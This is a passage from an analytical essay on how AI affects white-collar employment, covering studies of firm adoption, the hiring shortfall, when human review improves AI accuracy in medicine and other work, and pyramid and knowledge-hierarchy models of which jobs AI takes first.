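The first is the typing pool. Typists competed on speed and accuracy because every correction meant retyping. When word processors arrived, typists expected the jobs to go to those who learned the new machines. But once editing was easy, everyone else in the office could type their own documents, and typing no longer justified a full-time job. The formula above doesn't cover this case because it applies only if clients who want more of the work still buy it from the same occupation.

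Something similar seems to be happening to freelancers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online platforms fell by 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work grew. A client who pastes a letter into a chatbot is using AI instead of a translator, rather than switching to a translator who uses AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) summarises earlier research by Stevens, which found that companies that used to spend heavily on freelancers spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work.

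A typist's job was almost entirely one task, but most professional jobs combine several. When AI lowers the cost of one part of a varied job, people may buy more of the whole service. This happened with bank tellers, whose numbers grew as cash machines spread. Software developers are the most interesting current case because AI is so good at writing code. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites data from the jobs site Indeed showing that postings for developers grew faster over the past year than postings for other occupations. Employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, though more slowly than before. Some of the rise in postings may be a recovery from earlier cuts, and demand for developers depends on more than the cost of code. Still, the rise counts against the prediction that developers' jobs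 will disappear as typists' jobs did.

In his second case, Choudary argues that clothing factories have become much more productive, but that the gains went to companies like Shein, which decide what the factories make and when, rather than to the factories or their workers. The economic principle is that a surplus goes to whoever controls the scarcest thing that production needs, and a chatbot subscription isn't scarce because anyone can buy one. He understates the share that goes to customers, since Shein is known for its low prices. He may well be right about workers, and his view fits the Danish finding that using a chatbot had no measurable effect on pay.

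The third case is the most awkward for optimists, because workers lose out even though the amount of work increases. Streaming greatly increased music production and so the number of recording sessions, but session musicians found that the rates no longer justified the effort. People who expect AI to create jobs often cite the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient engines raised the total consumption of coal. Applied to labour, the paradox is the case where $e$ is above 1. Choudary replies that a musician can have more work than ever and still earn less from it.

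The example is weak evidence about AI. He blames the musicians' trouble on falling revenue per play, which has little to do with a tool that makes musicians more productive. He also suggests that economic indicators miss this kind of loss because they measure whether jobs continue, but earnings records like the Danish ones would show falling pay.

Whether AI lowers pay should depend on which tasks it takes over. In the theory reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, pay can rise when a technology handles the less expert tasks and demand for specialists expands, and it can fall when a technology makes expert skills available to more people. AI could therefore raise or lower a lawyer's pay even if she keeps her job. If it sorts her documents, she can spend the day negotiating, which fewer people can do. If it lets a paralegal draft contracts as well as she does, she has more competitors.

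### Firms that buy AI

Most evidence so far shows little change in firms' headcount after they adopt AI. Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had about the same total hours as others. A study by Federal Reserve economists Jessica Liu and Douglas Webber, cited by SIEPR, found no sign that firms posted fewer jobs after adopting AI. In US Census data, only 5 percent of firms report any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses.

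Kharazian and colleagues found a more dramatic result. Two of them work for Ramp, which processes companies' card payments and bills, so its records show when a firm starts paying for AI. The third works for Revelio Labs, which compiles staff numbers from public online career profiles. They linked the two companies' records for 21,559 US firms and counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They then compared adopters with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later would.

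The third of adopters that spent the most per employee, about $34 a month on average, had an estimated 10.2 percent more staff over the following two years than they would otherwise have had. Their entry-level staff grew by 12 percent. The remaining adopters spent less than $3 per employee, and their headcount did not change detectably. Among the heavy spenders, the estimated gain in staff with law degrees was about 1 percent, which could easily be chance.

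Ramp makes money from business spending, so the finding that heavy spending on AI goes with growth deserves scrutiny. Kharazian and colleagues published the checks that reveal the study's main weakness. Among heavy spenders, the headcounts of early and late adopters were already moving somewhat differently before the early group adopted, with significant differences in 3 of the 11 months tested. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire people at the same time, so the funding could explain both. About a third of all adopters had venture-capital backing, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted.

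The heavy spenders were also much smaller, with 27 employees on average against 193 at the other adopters. The 1,664 heavy spenders employed about 44,000 people in total before they adopted AI, so a 10 percent gain is only around 4,500 jobs. The other adopters employed roughly 768,000, so their estimated 0.6 percent fall is also about 4,500 jobs, and the margin of error ranges from a loss of some 28,000 to a gain of nearly 20,000. This calculation is rough because it applies the average percentage to large and small firms alike, but it suggests that the study can't show whether AI adoption raised or lowered total employment, even among the adopters in its sample.

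Growth at one firm can also come at another's expense. If one law firm cuts its prices by a third, it attracts clients from its rivals, so demand for its services is far more elastic than demand for legal work in general. The firm may hire while the profession shrinks. In a comparison of early and late adopters, the rivals' losses would make the early adopters look more successful.

Surveys of executives cover larger firms but rely on managers' own reports. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent.

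These forecasts imply a rough value for the elasticity that executives expect. If output rises by 0.8 percent when productivity rises by 1.4 percent, and firms pass the whole saving on to customers, $e$ is about 0.57. The formula then gives a 0.6 percent fall in employment, nearly the same as the executives' own forecast. If firms plan to keep part of the saving, they could face a higher elasticity. Employees whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent, which would require output to grow faster than productivity.

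Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller ones expected modest gains. In a paper co-written by John Graham, who directs Duke University's survey of chief financial officers, 44 percent of finance chiefs expected AI-related job cuts (Black Enterprise, 2026). The expected cuts amount to about 502,000 US jobs, or 0.4 percent of the total, and about half are white-collar.

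### The white-collar shortfall

A count of all white-collar jobs isn't distorted by firms taking business from one another. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the retraining non-profit RAISE US published such a count in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the main result, that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers not hiring, rather than to layoffs.

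RAISE US has an interest in the subject because it exists to retrain workers and its funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft (Constantin, 2026, *RAISE US*). But the report warns that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend line. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated a gap twice as large, using a somewhat larger group of jobs in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. Employment in these industries grew by 1.9 percent a year from 2015 to 2019. By February 2026 it was about 3 million jobs, or 8 percent, below what it would have been if that growth had continued.

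Levanon doubts that the shortfall is a correction for earlier overhiring in technology, because the information sector accounts for less than a tenth of it and total employment in the group had only just returned to trend by late 2022. This is a good argument. He also argues that a temporary disturbance would produce a narrowing gap, and this one is widening. That is less convincing, because the trend line rises by about 700,000 jobs a year, so the gap widens by that much in any year when employment is flat, whatever the cause.

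Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in these industries fell by 1.9 percent from its peak in November 2022 while their contribution to GDP kept growing. In terms of the formula, demand grew more slowly than output per worker. AI would produce this pattern if elasticity were below 1, but so would better conventional software or managers who stopped keeping spare staff.

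The timing casts doubt on AI as the cause of the fall in white-collar employment. Employment peaked in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, when hardly any company could have reorganised around it. SIEPR cites two papers showing that hiring in AI-exposed occupations fell after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out. AI could still have become the cause later, as the models improved and more firms adopted them.

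The amount of time AI saves also suggests that AI can't be the whole explanation. If employers had turned every hour that US workers say AI saves them into staff cuts, with no extra output, employment would be about 2.2 percent lower, by the figures Nordqvist reported. The Burning Glass shortfall is 4.5 percent. The figure for white-collar workers should be higher than 2.2 percent because they use AI more than others do, and workers' estimates leave out tasks that software now does with no worker involved. Even so, attributing the full 1.5 million to AI would take rather extreme assumptions.

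By contrast, Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) reports that professional and business services added about 70,000 jobs in October, the latest month with figures. Bill Driscoll of the staffing company Robert Half said that companies that had hoped to replace people with AI now increasingly wanted people who could work with it, though his company makes money when others hire. One month's gain also doesn't establish a turnaround. At 70,000 a month, adding 1.5 million jobs would take about 21 months, and by then the trend line would have risen further.

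### Posts that nobody fills

An employer can cut many jobs without dismissing anyone. Suppose the law firm with 30 lawyers needs only 20, and 15 percent of its lawyers leave each year to retire, move or take other jobs. If it stops hiring, it has 25 or 26 lawyers after one year, about 22 after two and about 18 after three. Levanon describes the same process on a national scale, with managers deciding not to hire one quarter and again the next. Human-resources executives cited by SIEPR also see AI's effects mostly in employers merging roles and avoiding hiring.

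Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used US employer records to compare industries within each state by their exposure to AI. The study found that employment of workers in their early twenties fell in the most exposed industries mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

When a firm leaves a post empty, no identifiable person has replaced anyone. If a lawyer leaves by choice and the remaining lawyers, who all use AI, take on larger caseloads, they are still doing their own jobs. The person who would have filled the vacancy never applied, because the firm never advertised it. She may be working elsewhere or still looking, and she may be better with AI than anyone at the firm. The remaining lawyers could be said to have collectively taken her job, which would fit the slogan's wording. But the slogan's advice to learn AI would not have helped her get that job, because her skills would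 not have led the firm to open the post.

She also wouldn't appear among Gallup's laid-off workers, because she never had the job. She may not show up in unemployment figures either. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. To count people like her, researchers have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI. The Burning Glass Institute tried two trend lines and estimated a shortfall of 1.5 million jobs with one and 3 million with the other.

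## When a person with AI does better than AI alone

A law firm that shrinks from 30 lawyers to 20 because AI speeds up part of the work still needs those 20 to do the rest. But the slogan also implies that a person will take your job even if AI can do the same tasks. An employer has a reason to keep a person on those tasks if she improves the results, which depends on how often AI is right and how well she can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

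### What the person has to get right

Suppose AI answers a question correctly with probability $a$, and a person reviews every answer. She corrects a share $c$ of the wrong answers and mistakenly overrules a share $f$ of the right ones. The two together are right with probability

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c.$$

The first term covers the right answers she leaves alone, and the second covers the wrong ones she corrects. Since AI alone is right with probability $a$, she improves the result only if $(1-a)c$ is greater than $af$, or

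$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

To do better than AI alone, a person using it has to correct more of its answers than she spoils. This gets harder as AI improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil.

| AI is right | $c/f$ must exceed | Right answers she can afford to spoil if she corrects 30% of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 | 30% |
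| 83% of the time | about 4.9 | about 6% |
| 95% of the time | 19 | about 1.6% |

If a person ignores the AI and always gives her own answer, and she is right with probability $h$ whether or not the AI is, then $c = h$ and $f = 1-h$. The condition reduces to $h > a$, so she helps only if she is better than the AI. Someone who is worse than the AI overall can still help, but only by choosing when to overrule it. For example, a junior lawyer who knows that the client's warehouse burned down last week should correct an AI's contract draft that assumes the warehouse is still standing, even if the AI drafts better contracts than she does.

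The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If the errors she corrects would have done an average harm of $C$, and the errors she introduces do an average harm of $D$, the threshold becomes $\frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{D}{C}$. With AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the threshold falls from 19 to 1.9 if the errors she corrects are ten times as harmful as the ones she introduces. This is a strong argument for keeping people in medicine and law, where one missed deadline can do more harm than many clumsy paragraphs.

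An accuracy score also doesn't show how serious the errors are. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, cites a test of 31 language models on 100 real cases that family doctors had referred to specialists for advice. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases, and their safety was only moderately related to their scores on tests of medical knowledge.

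The benefit of human review has to be weighed against the reviewer's time. Suppose she corrects 40 percent of wrong answers and spoils only 1 percent of right ones, which would be very good work. If AI is right half the time, she adds one correct answer for about every five cases she reviews. At 15 minutes a case, that takes an hour and a quarter. If AI is right 95 percent of the time, adding one correct answer takes about 95 cases, or 24 hours. A hospital might pay for three days' work to get one more diagnosis right, but a company that sends out routine letters probably wouldn't.

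The formula also applies only when someone has already asked the question and it has a right answer. A divorcing client has to decide whether she cares more about keeping the house or settling quickly, and a lawyer can help her. Someone also has to take responsibility if the advice is wrong, so an employer may keep a person who adds nothing to accuracy. But a lawyer can set goals and take responsibility for many more cases than she could handle by hand, so these reasons for keeping people don't imply keeping as many.

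### Chess teams

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both he and his opponent could consult a computer. A 2005 tournament let people and computers team up however they liked. Grandmasters with strong machines took part, but two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at getting the programs to look deeply into the right positions. People still cite the result as evidence that a person with AI will beat AI alone.

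The advantage didn't last, because chess programs kept improving until even the best players could seldom find a mistake in the programs' moves. Players in correspondence chess may use computers and can think about a move for days, but nearly all games at the top level now end in draws, so it is hard to see what the person adds. Chess is an unfavourable case for people, though, because the goal never changes and the program has the entire position. A chess player has no relevant outside knowledge to add, unlike the junior lawyer who knows about the warehouse.

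### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments, covering many kinds of work, that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combinations to do quite a bit better, but "it was statistically significantly worse".

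People with AI did usually outperform people without it, but the combinations fell short because the AI alone was often better still. Adding the AI tended to help where people were better than the AI, and adding a person tended to hurt where the AI was better. This would follow from the condition if people who know a subject better than the AI are also better at spotting its mistakes. Combinations showed performance losses in decisions, such as classifying an image, but more promise in creative work, such as writing.

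The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, according to the abstract in The Living Library, so few can have used anything like a current chatbot. Better AI makes the condition harder to meet, but newer systems can also explain their answers and respond to objections, which might help a person judge those answers.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in the meta-analysis and argued that most of them gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI, as participants often never found out which of their answers were right. Human–AI combinations did better in studies that gave this feedback, especially when the AI also gave explanations. A radiologist who later sees the biopsy results gets such feedback, but a lawyer whose contract never leads to a dispute may never learn that a clause was badly drafted.

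People can also contribute without being able to overrule the AI. The same paper notes that researchers have often obtained better results than the person or the AI alone by collecting their judgements separately and combining them statistically. A person with the final say may give her own opinion too much weight, but a formula can give it a small weight when the AI is usually more accurate.

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, groups tried to guess a hidden word and received a score for how close in meaning each guess was. Groups that mixed people and AI did better than groups of only people or only AI, partly because each player saw the best guess so far, so a bad guess did not erase a good one. In the formula's terms, $f$ was close to zero, and a person needed only an occasional good idea to be useful. Programmers have a similar advantage when they can test whether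 a change works before accepting it, but a doctor choosing between two diagnoses often can't test them first.

### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine has the best evidence on when a person with AI does better than AI alone, because several trials have measured doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone. In 2024 Goh and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and the others had only conventional reference sources. Physicians earned points for weighing the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis as well as for the final answer.

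The physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

The physicians in the trial may have received worse answers than GPT-4 gave on its own, because they wrote their own prompts without any special training, while the researchers wrote the prompt for GPT-4's solo attempt with care. The trial therefore doesn't show that the physicians saw the right answers and rejected them. Better training, or software that reads the whole case automatically, could close some of the gap. But with such software, the physician's skill at using AI also matters less.

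Goh and colleagues ran a second trial, published in 2025, on what to do for a patient, such as which treatment to choose. In the same year McDuff and colleagues published a trial that used difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and a medical version of a Google model. They asked how often the right diagnosis appeared in a list of up to ten. The comment in Nature Medicine gives these results:

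| Trial | What it measured | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning, 6 cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Decisions about care, 5 cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Right diagnosis in top ten, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Doctors with AI scored higher than doctors alone in all three trials, but never higher than AI alone. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center titled its announcement of the second trial *Better Together* (2025), which is accurate only for the doctors, who scored seven points higher with AI than without it.

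The McDuff results allow a rough estimate of how often doctors dropped a correct diagnosis that the AI had listed. AI alone listed the right diagnosis in 59.1 percent of cases, and doctors with AI did so in 51.7 percent. If the doctors saw the same lists and never added a right diagnosis that the AI had missed, they dropped the right one in 7.4/59.1 of the cases where the AI had it, or about one in eight. If they did add some, they dropped more. As in the first Goh trial, the doctors may not have seen the same lists, so this calculation only illustrates the formula and doesn't measure $f$.

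AI alone has improved since these trials. According to the comment, OpenAI's o1 model scored 97 percent on diagnostic reasoning in a 2026 study in Science by Brodeur and colleagues, while physicians scored 74 percent. On decisions about care, o1 scored 89 percent and physicians scored 34 percent. The study also used the records of 76 real emergency patients. At the first assessment, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or something very close in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with a human figure of 55.3 percent, a difference of nine patients.

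Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) illustrates the study with a patient whose symptoms get worse after treatment for a blood clot in the lungs. The doctors suspect that the medication isn't working, but the AI finds a history of lupus in the records and correctly suggests that lupus has inflamed the heart. Here the AI corrects the doctors, whereas the slogan treats AI as a tool and so leads people to expect doctors to correct the AI. Still, the model read only text and examined no patients. "In no way are we advocating that AI is ready to replace physicians", Peter Brodeur said, as quoted by Digital Health Insights (2026). He and his colleagues want trials that follow patients as doctors treat them.

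### Microsoft's diagnostic system

A common objection to such studies is that a doctor has already done much of the work by selecting the relevant facts for the written case. To meet this objection, Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. Each starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis.

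A language model with the full case file plays the patient and the laboratory. It reveals a finding only in response to a specific question or test. If the original article doesn't include a result, the model makes up a plausible one, because a reply of "not available" would tell the doctor that she was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and found eight possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Another model grades the final answer and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct diagnosis.

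Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a team of five doctors, with no person in any of the roles. One doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work for consistency.

In the version of the study that Science published in October 2026, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of these very hard cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. The smaller gap on typical cases suggests that the journal's rare diseases exaggerate the system's advantage, but 33 points is still large.

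Neither the 2025 paper's comparison nor EconoTimes' account of the published results includes a group of physicians who used MAI-DxO. The study shows that AI beat individual physicians, but not whether a physician would have improved or worsened the AI's results. To avoid lowering the AI's accuracy of 83 percent, she would have to be at least about 4.9 times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to overrule a right one. If she corrected a fifth of the wrong diagnoses, she could overrule only about 4 percent of the right ones. Generalists who correctly diagnose 36 percent of these cases on their own would probably find that difficult, although a specialist might manage it in her own field. Microsoft did not test teams of specialists, who would normally handle patients like these.

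The requirement has risen quickly. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly diagnosed 49.3 percent of the same cases, which puts the threshold at about 1. A physician who corrected a fifth of GPT-4o's wrong diagnoses could have changed about a fifth of its right ones to wrong ones without lowering overall accuracy. With MAI-DxO, the limit on right diagnoses changed to wrong ones is 4 percent, as noted above.

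Microsoft plans to test the system on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. The test should show whether the results hold outside a simulation, but it won't show whether physicians improve on the system's work unless the hospital also tests the two together.

### Breast-cancer screening in Sweden

In a trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, radiologists working with AI got better results than those working without it (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*). Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software rated each scan's risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. Most scans then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk went to two.

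Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, while two radiologists without it detected 73.8 percent. The AI group did this without raising more false alarms. In that group, 12 percent fewer women found out between screenings that they had cancer, but this difference was not statistically significant. These results suggest that AI can improve an expert's work in ordinary practice.

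The trial's results don't show that the radiologists improved on the AI, because the trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone. They also don't show that the work still needs as many people. In the interim results, reading workload fell by 44 percent. A radiologist with AI was still there at the end of the trial, as the slogan predicts, but the AI had in effect replaced the second radiologist on most scans. Reading mammograms is only part of a radiologist's job, however.

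### Whole projects

Many white-collar jobs involve longer projects, with files, instructions and a client to satisfy, rather than a single answer like a diagnosis. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI on such projects, using work that clients had paid freelancers to do, including design, video animation and data analysis. It measures how often reviewers judge the AI's result to be at least as good as the professional's.

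The best system scored 2.5 percent when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even the best of these models failed on most projects, so a client who wanted reliable work had good reason to involve a person.

At 41.3 percent, the condition requires a ratio of only 0.7, so a reviewer could help even if she were somewhat more likely to spoil a good project than to rescue a bad one. Anyone as good as the original freelancer should do far better than that. But rescuing a project may mean redoing most of it, so the saving depends on how quickly the reviewer can tell that the AI's version is inadequate. The score has also risen by nearly 39 points in 13 months. If it reached 83 percent, as in Microsoft's test,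 freelancers would face the same high threshold as the physicians in that test.

### From assistance to delegation

In these tests, researchers give AI the whole task, but most workers still give it only part of one. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey, conducted with the polling company Ipsos, that asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common office tasks. Among people who design computer systems or software, 57 percent used AI for that task, but only 10 percent said it did all or nearly all of the work. For every other task, that share was below 7 percent.

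Even so, 20 percent of all the workers said AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common was analyzing data, which 7.1 percent mentioned. This comes close to what the slogan describes, because a person with AI has taken over work that someone else used to do. But the worker who gives the task to AI may never have done it herself.

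*Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week* (Allwork.Space, 2026) covers an earlier Epoch AI and Ipsos survey, in which 20 percent of full-time workers said AI had taken over parts of their job and 15 percent said it had let them take on new kinds of work. The later survey also produced a figure of 20 percent, but it asked a different question, so the match doesn't show that delegation stayed the same between March and July.

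Workers in the July survey used 66 percent of the AI's output with minor edits or none, and heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5 percent. They left just 6 percent unchanged, so people were still involved in nearly all of it. It is less clear how much they contributed, because someone who makes only small changes may be starting with good output or may be missing serious mistakes. Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality.

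Workers reported that 53 percent of tasks took less time when AI did most or all of the work, compared with 37 percent when it only helped. About one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before, regardless of how much of the work AI did. Workers may be delegating the tasks AI does best, but if the time savings are real, employers have a reason to encourage full delegation wherever it works.

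A larger survey finds that use is broad but far from universal. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked US workers in four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026 which of their main tasks they regularly did with AI's help. More than 80 percent of occupations had adoption rates above 20 percent. The highest rate for any single task was 61.3 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. The question was about help, so the answers don't distinguish a worker who asks for a summary from one who hands over the entire report. The survey also misses AI that runs in the background unnoticed, and neither survey can count tasks that an employer has automated if no worker is left to ask about them.

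Generative AI has repeatedly outscored physicians on diagnostic tests, but few people use it for medical work. Only 4.2 percent of workers who evaluate patients' or clients' conditions or treatments used it for that task, and only 4.9 percent of those who prescribe treatments or devices did. Based on what AI could do, Bick and colleagues would have expected about 18 and 26 percent. They suggest that regulation, privacy and legal liability hold people back.

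## Models of which jobs AI takes first and last

When a worker can no longer improve on AI's results, her employer loses the main reason to keep her on the task. The order in which AI masters tasks therefore helps determine which jobs it takes first. In the pyramid model, AI starts with simple, junior work and moves upward. Several authors have made this idea more precise, some with stages and some with equations, and they disagree about what happens to the people at the top.

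### Pyramid replacement

The starkest model is "pyramid replacement", from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They apply it to medium-sized and large white-collar companies, which have many junior employees and few senior ones. Juniors keep getting promoted or leaving, so these companies must hire graduates every year just to stay the same size. The graduates learn how the company works by doing its simplest tasks.

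The argument starts from an AI system that does entry-level work better and faster than any junior employee. It costs $10,000 a year, which Drago and Laine put at a saving of at least 80 percent. A company could ignore the system, dismiss its juniors at once, or stop replacing the ones who move up. They expect most companies to stop replacing people, and they describe what follows as AI improves:

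1. Companies hire fewer entry-level employees.
2. Entry-level hiring ends, and hiring for the next level up shrinks fast.
3. Companies lay off the entry-level employees they still have, often when a recession or a bad quarter gives them an occasion, and AI starts to affect management.
4. AI performs almost all roles.
5. Only the top executives remain, and they direct a large number of AI agents.
6. Some boards conclude that AI runs the company better than the executives do, and the company operates from day to day without human staff.

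Competition drives the process, because a company that keeps its staff has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Drago and Laine also expect people to start slowing the AI down and making its results worse. This happened in the medical trials, where reviewers introduced more errors than they corrected.

In this account, juniors go first because their work is simpler and their jobs are easier to cut. A company can shrink its junior staff by cancelling a recruitment round, but it usually has to dismiss someone to remove a department head. Junior posts would therefore probably disappear first even if AI did senior work equally well, so a fall in junior hiring doesn't show that AI can't do what seniors do.

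Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions, high costs, sceptical executives or a lack of competition could slow the whole process. They expect some functions to go sooner than others at the same level of seniority, with software engineering first, so a company may be better described as several pyramids. They expect tasks that require months of planning, and work whose quality is hard to judge objectively, to be automated later. In some industries, prestige and soft skills may protect senior people. They call the sixth stage their most speculative because taste, local knowledge and long-term planning might keep human chief executives ahead of AI. They also leave out the extra work that customers may buy as prices fall, so employment may fall less in the middle stages than they expect.

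Many people in the legal business accept the early stages and reject the later ones. Wolters Kluwer (2026), reporting on a panel of lawyers and technology executives, concludes that AI is automating routine drafting and research while judgement, relationships and accountability become more important. One panelist, Justin Wales of Crypto.com, said first drafts and initial research were "being displaced very, very quickly", but he expected lawyers who spend their time dealing with people to charge higher rates. Thomson Reuters goes further and calls independent judgement the "irreplaceable core of legal practice". Wolters Kluwer and Thomson Reuters both sell AI to lawyers, who will buy it more readily if they believe it can't replace them.

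Both camps expect AI to take junior work first, so the loss of that work can't show which of them is right. They disagree about whether AI will stop at some level, and some reasons for thinking it will are stronger than others. Judgement is a weaker reason, because AI may come to have more of it than a given lawyer. Wales's own examples were knowing the judge, the regulator and the person on the other side. A lawyer could keep those advantages even if AI reasoned better than she did, but they depend more on her contacts than on her expertise.

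The account of another panelist, the lawyer Maria Dymitruk, doesn't fit a simple pyramid. She said AI takes over young lawyers' tasks and leaves them with harder ones. Young lawyers used to write drafts for their seniors to correct, but now AI writes the draft in seconds and even a very young lawyer has to evaluate it. Dymitruk considers evaluation the hardest part of the job, and it used to fall mostly to people with five to ten years' experience.

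### Knowledge hierarchies

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) offers a formal model of the pyramid that explains why firms have layers. Finding the right expert for each problem takes time and effort, so firms do better when most workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest to a specialist, who then spends her time only on problems that need her.

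Suppose a firm receives 1,000 problems a week, spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1. Its 100 juniors try 10 problems each and solve those up to 0.7. They pass the other 300 to 10 seniors, who solve 30 each.

Now the firm buys AI that also solves problems up to 0.7. It no longer needs the juniors, but the same 300 problems still reach the seniors, so all 10 keep their jobs. If the service gets cheaper and clients bring in twice as many problems as a result, 600 reach the seniors and the firm needs 20 of them. AI that solves problems up to 0.9 leaves the seniors only 100 of every 1,000 problems, so the firm needs three or four of them unless its volume triples.

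| AI solves problems up to | Juniors needed | Seniors needed | Weekly problems needed to keep 10 seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 6 or 7 | 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3 or 4 | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1, part-time | 30,000 |

The middle columns assume 1,000 problems a week. At that volume, raising AI's level $a$ from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the seniors' work. Once $a$ passes 0.7, the firm needs $0.3/(1-a)$ times its original volume to keep all its seniors.

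Cheaper service can delay the decline in senior jobs. Suppose a senior earns three times as much as a junior, AI costs nothing and the firm passes every saving on to its clients. If demand elasticity is 0.47, demand doubles when AI replaces the juniors, and the number of seniors rises from 10 to 20. As AI improves further, the number of seniors falls to 11 at an AI level of 0.9, about 8 at 0.95 and 3 at 0.99. Once the juniors are gone, the seniors' pay is the firm's only cost, so like the 30 lawyers in the earlier example, the seniors keep their numbers only if elasticity is at least 1.

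Senior workers can therefore gain from AI at first and lose from it later. If AI replaces the juniors while a senior's own workload grows, it complements her at that point, but that may not last.

The example also assumes that AI hands every problem it can't solve to the seniors. If it gives wrong answers without warning, the seniors have to check its answers to all 1,000 problems. If a check takes a tenth as long as solving a hard problem, the checking takes the time of another three or four seniors, which doubles the number the firm needs at a level of 0.9. Seniors' jobs therefore depend on both how many mistakes AI makes and how well it detects them.

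A single scale of difficulty is a bigger simplification. *The Turing Valley* (2024) presents an economic model in which knowledge has several dimensions, so a person and an AI system can't be ranked on one scale. Each can solve problems the other can't, and together they can solve some that neither could solve alone. For example, AI might know the inheritance law of 50 countries, while a lawyer knows which settlement two quarrelling brothers would accept. AI would come closer to replacing her if it understood people better, but not if it only learned more law.

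### Pay and position in the hierarchy

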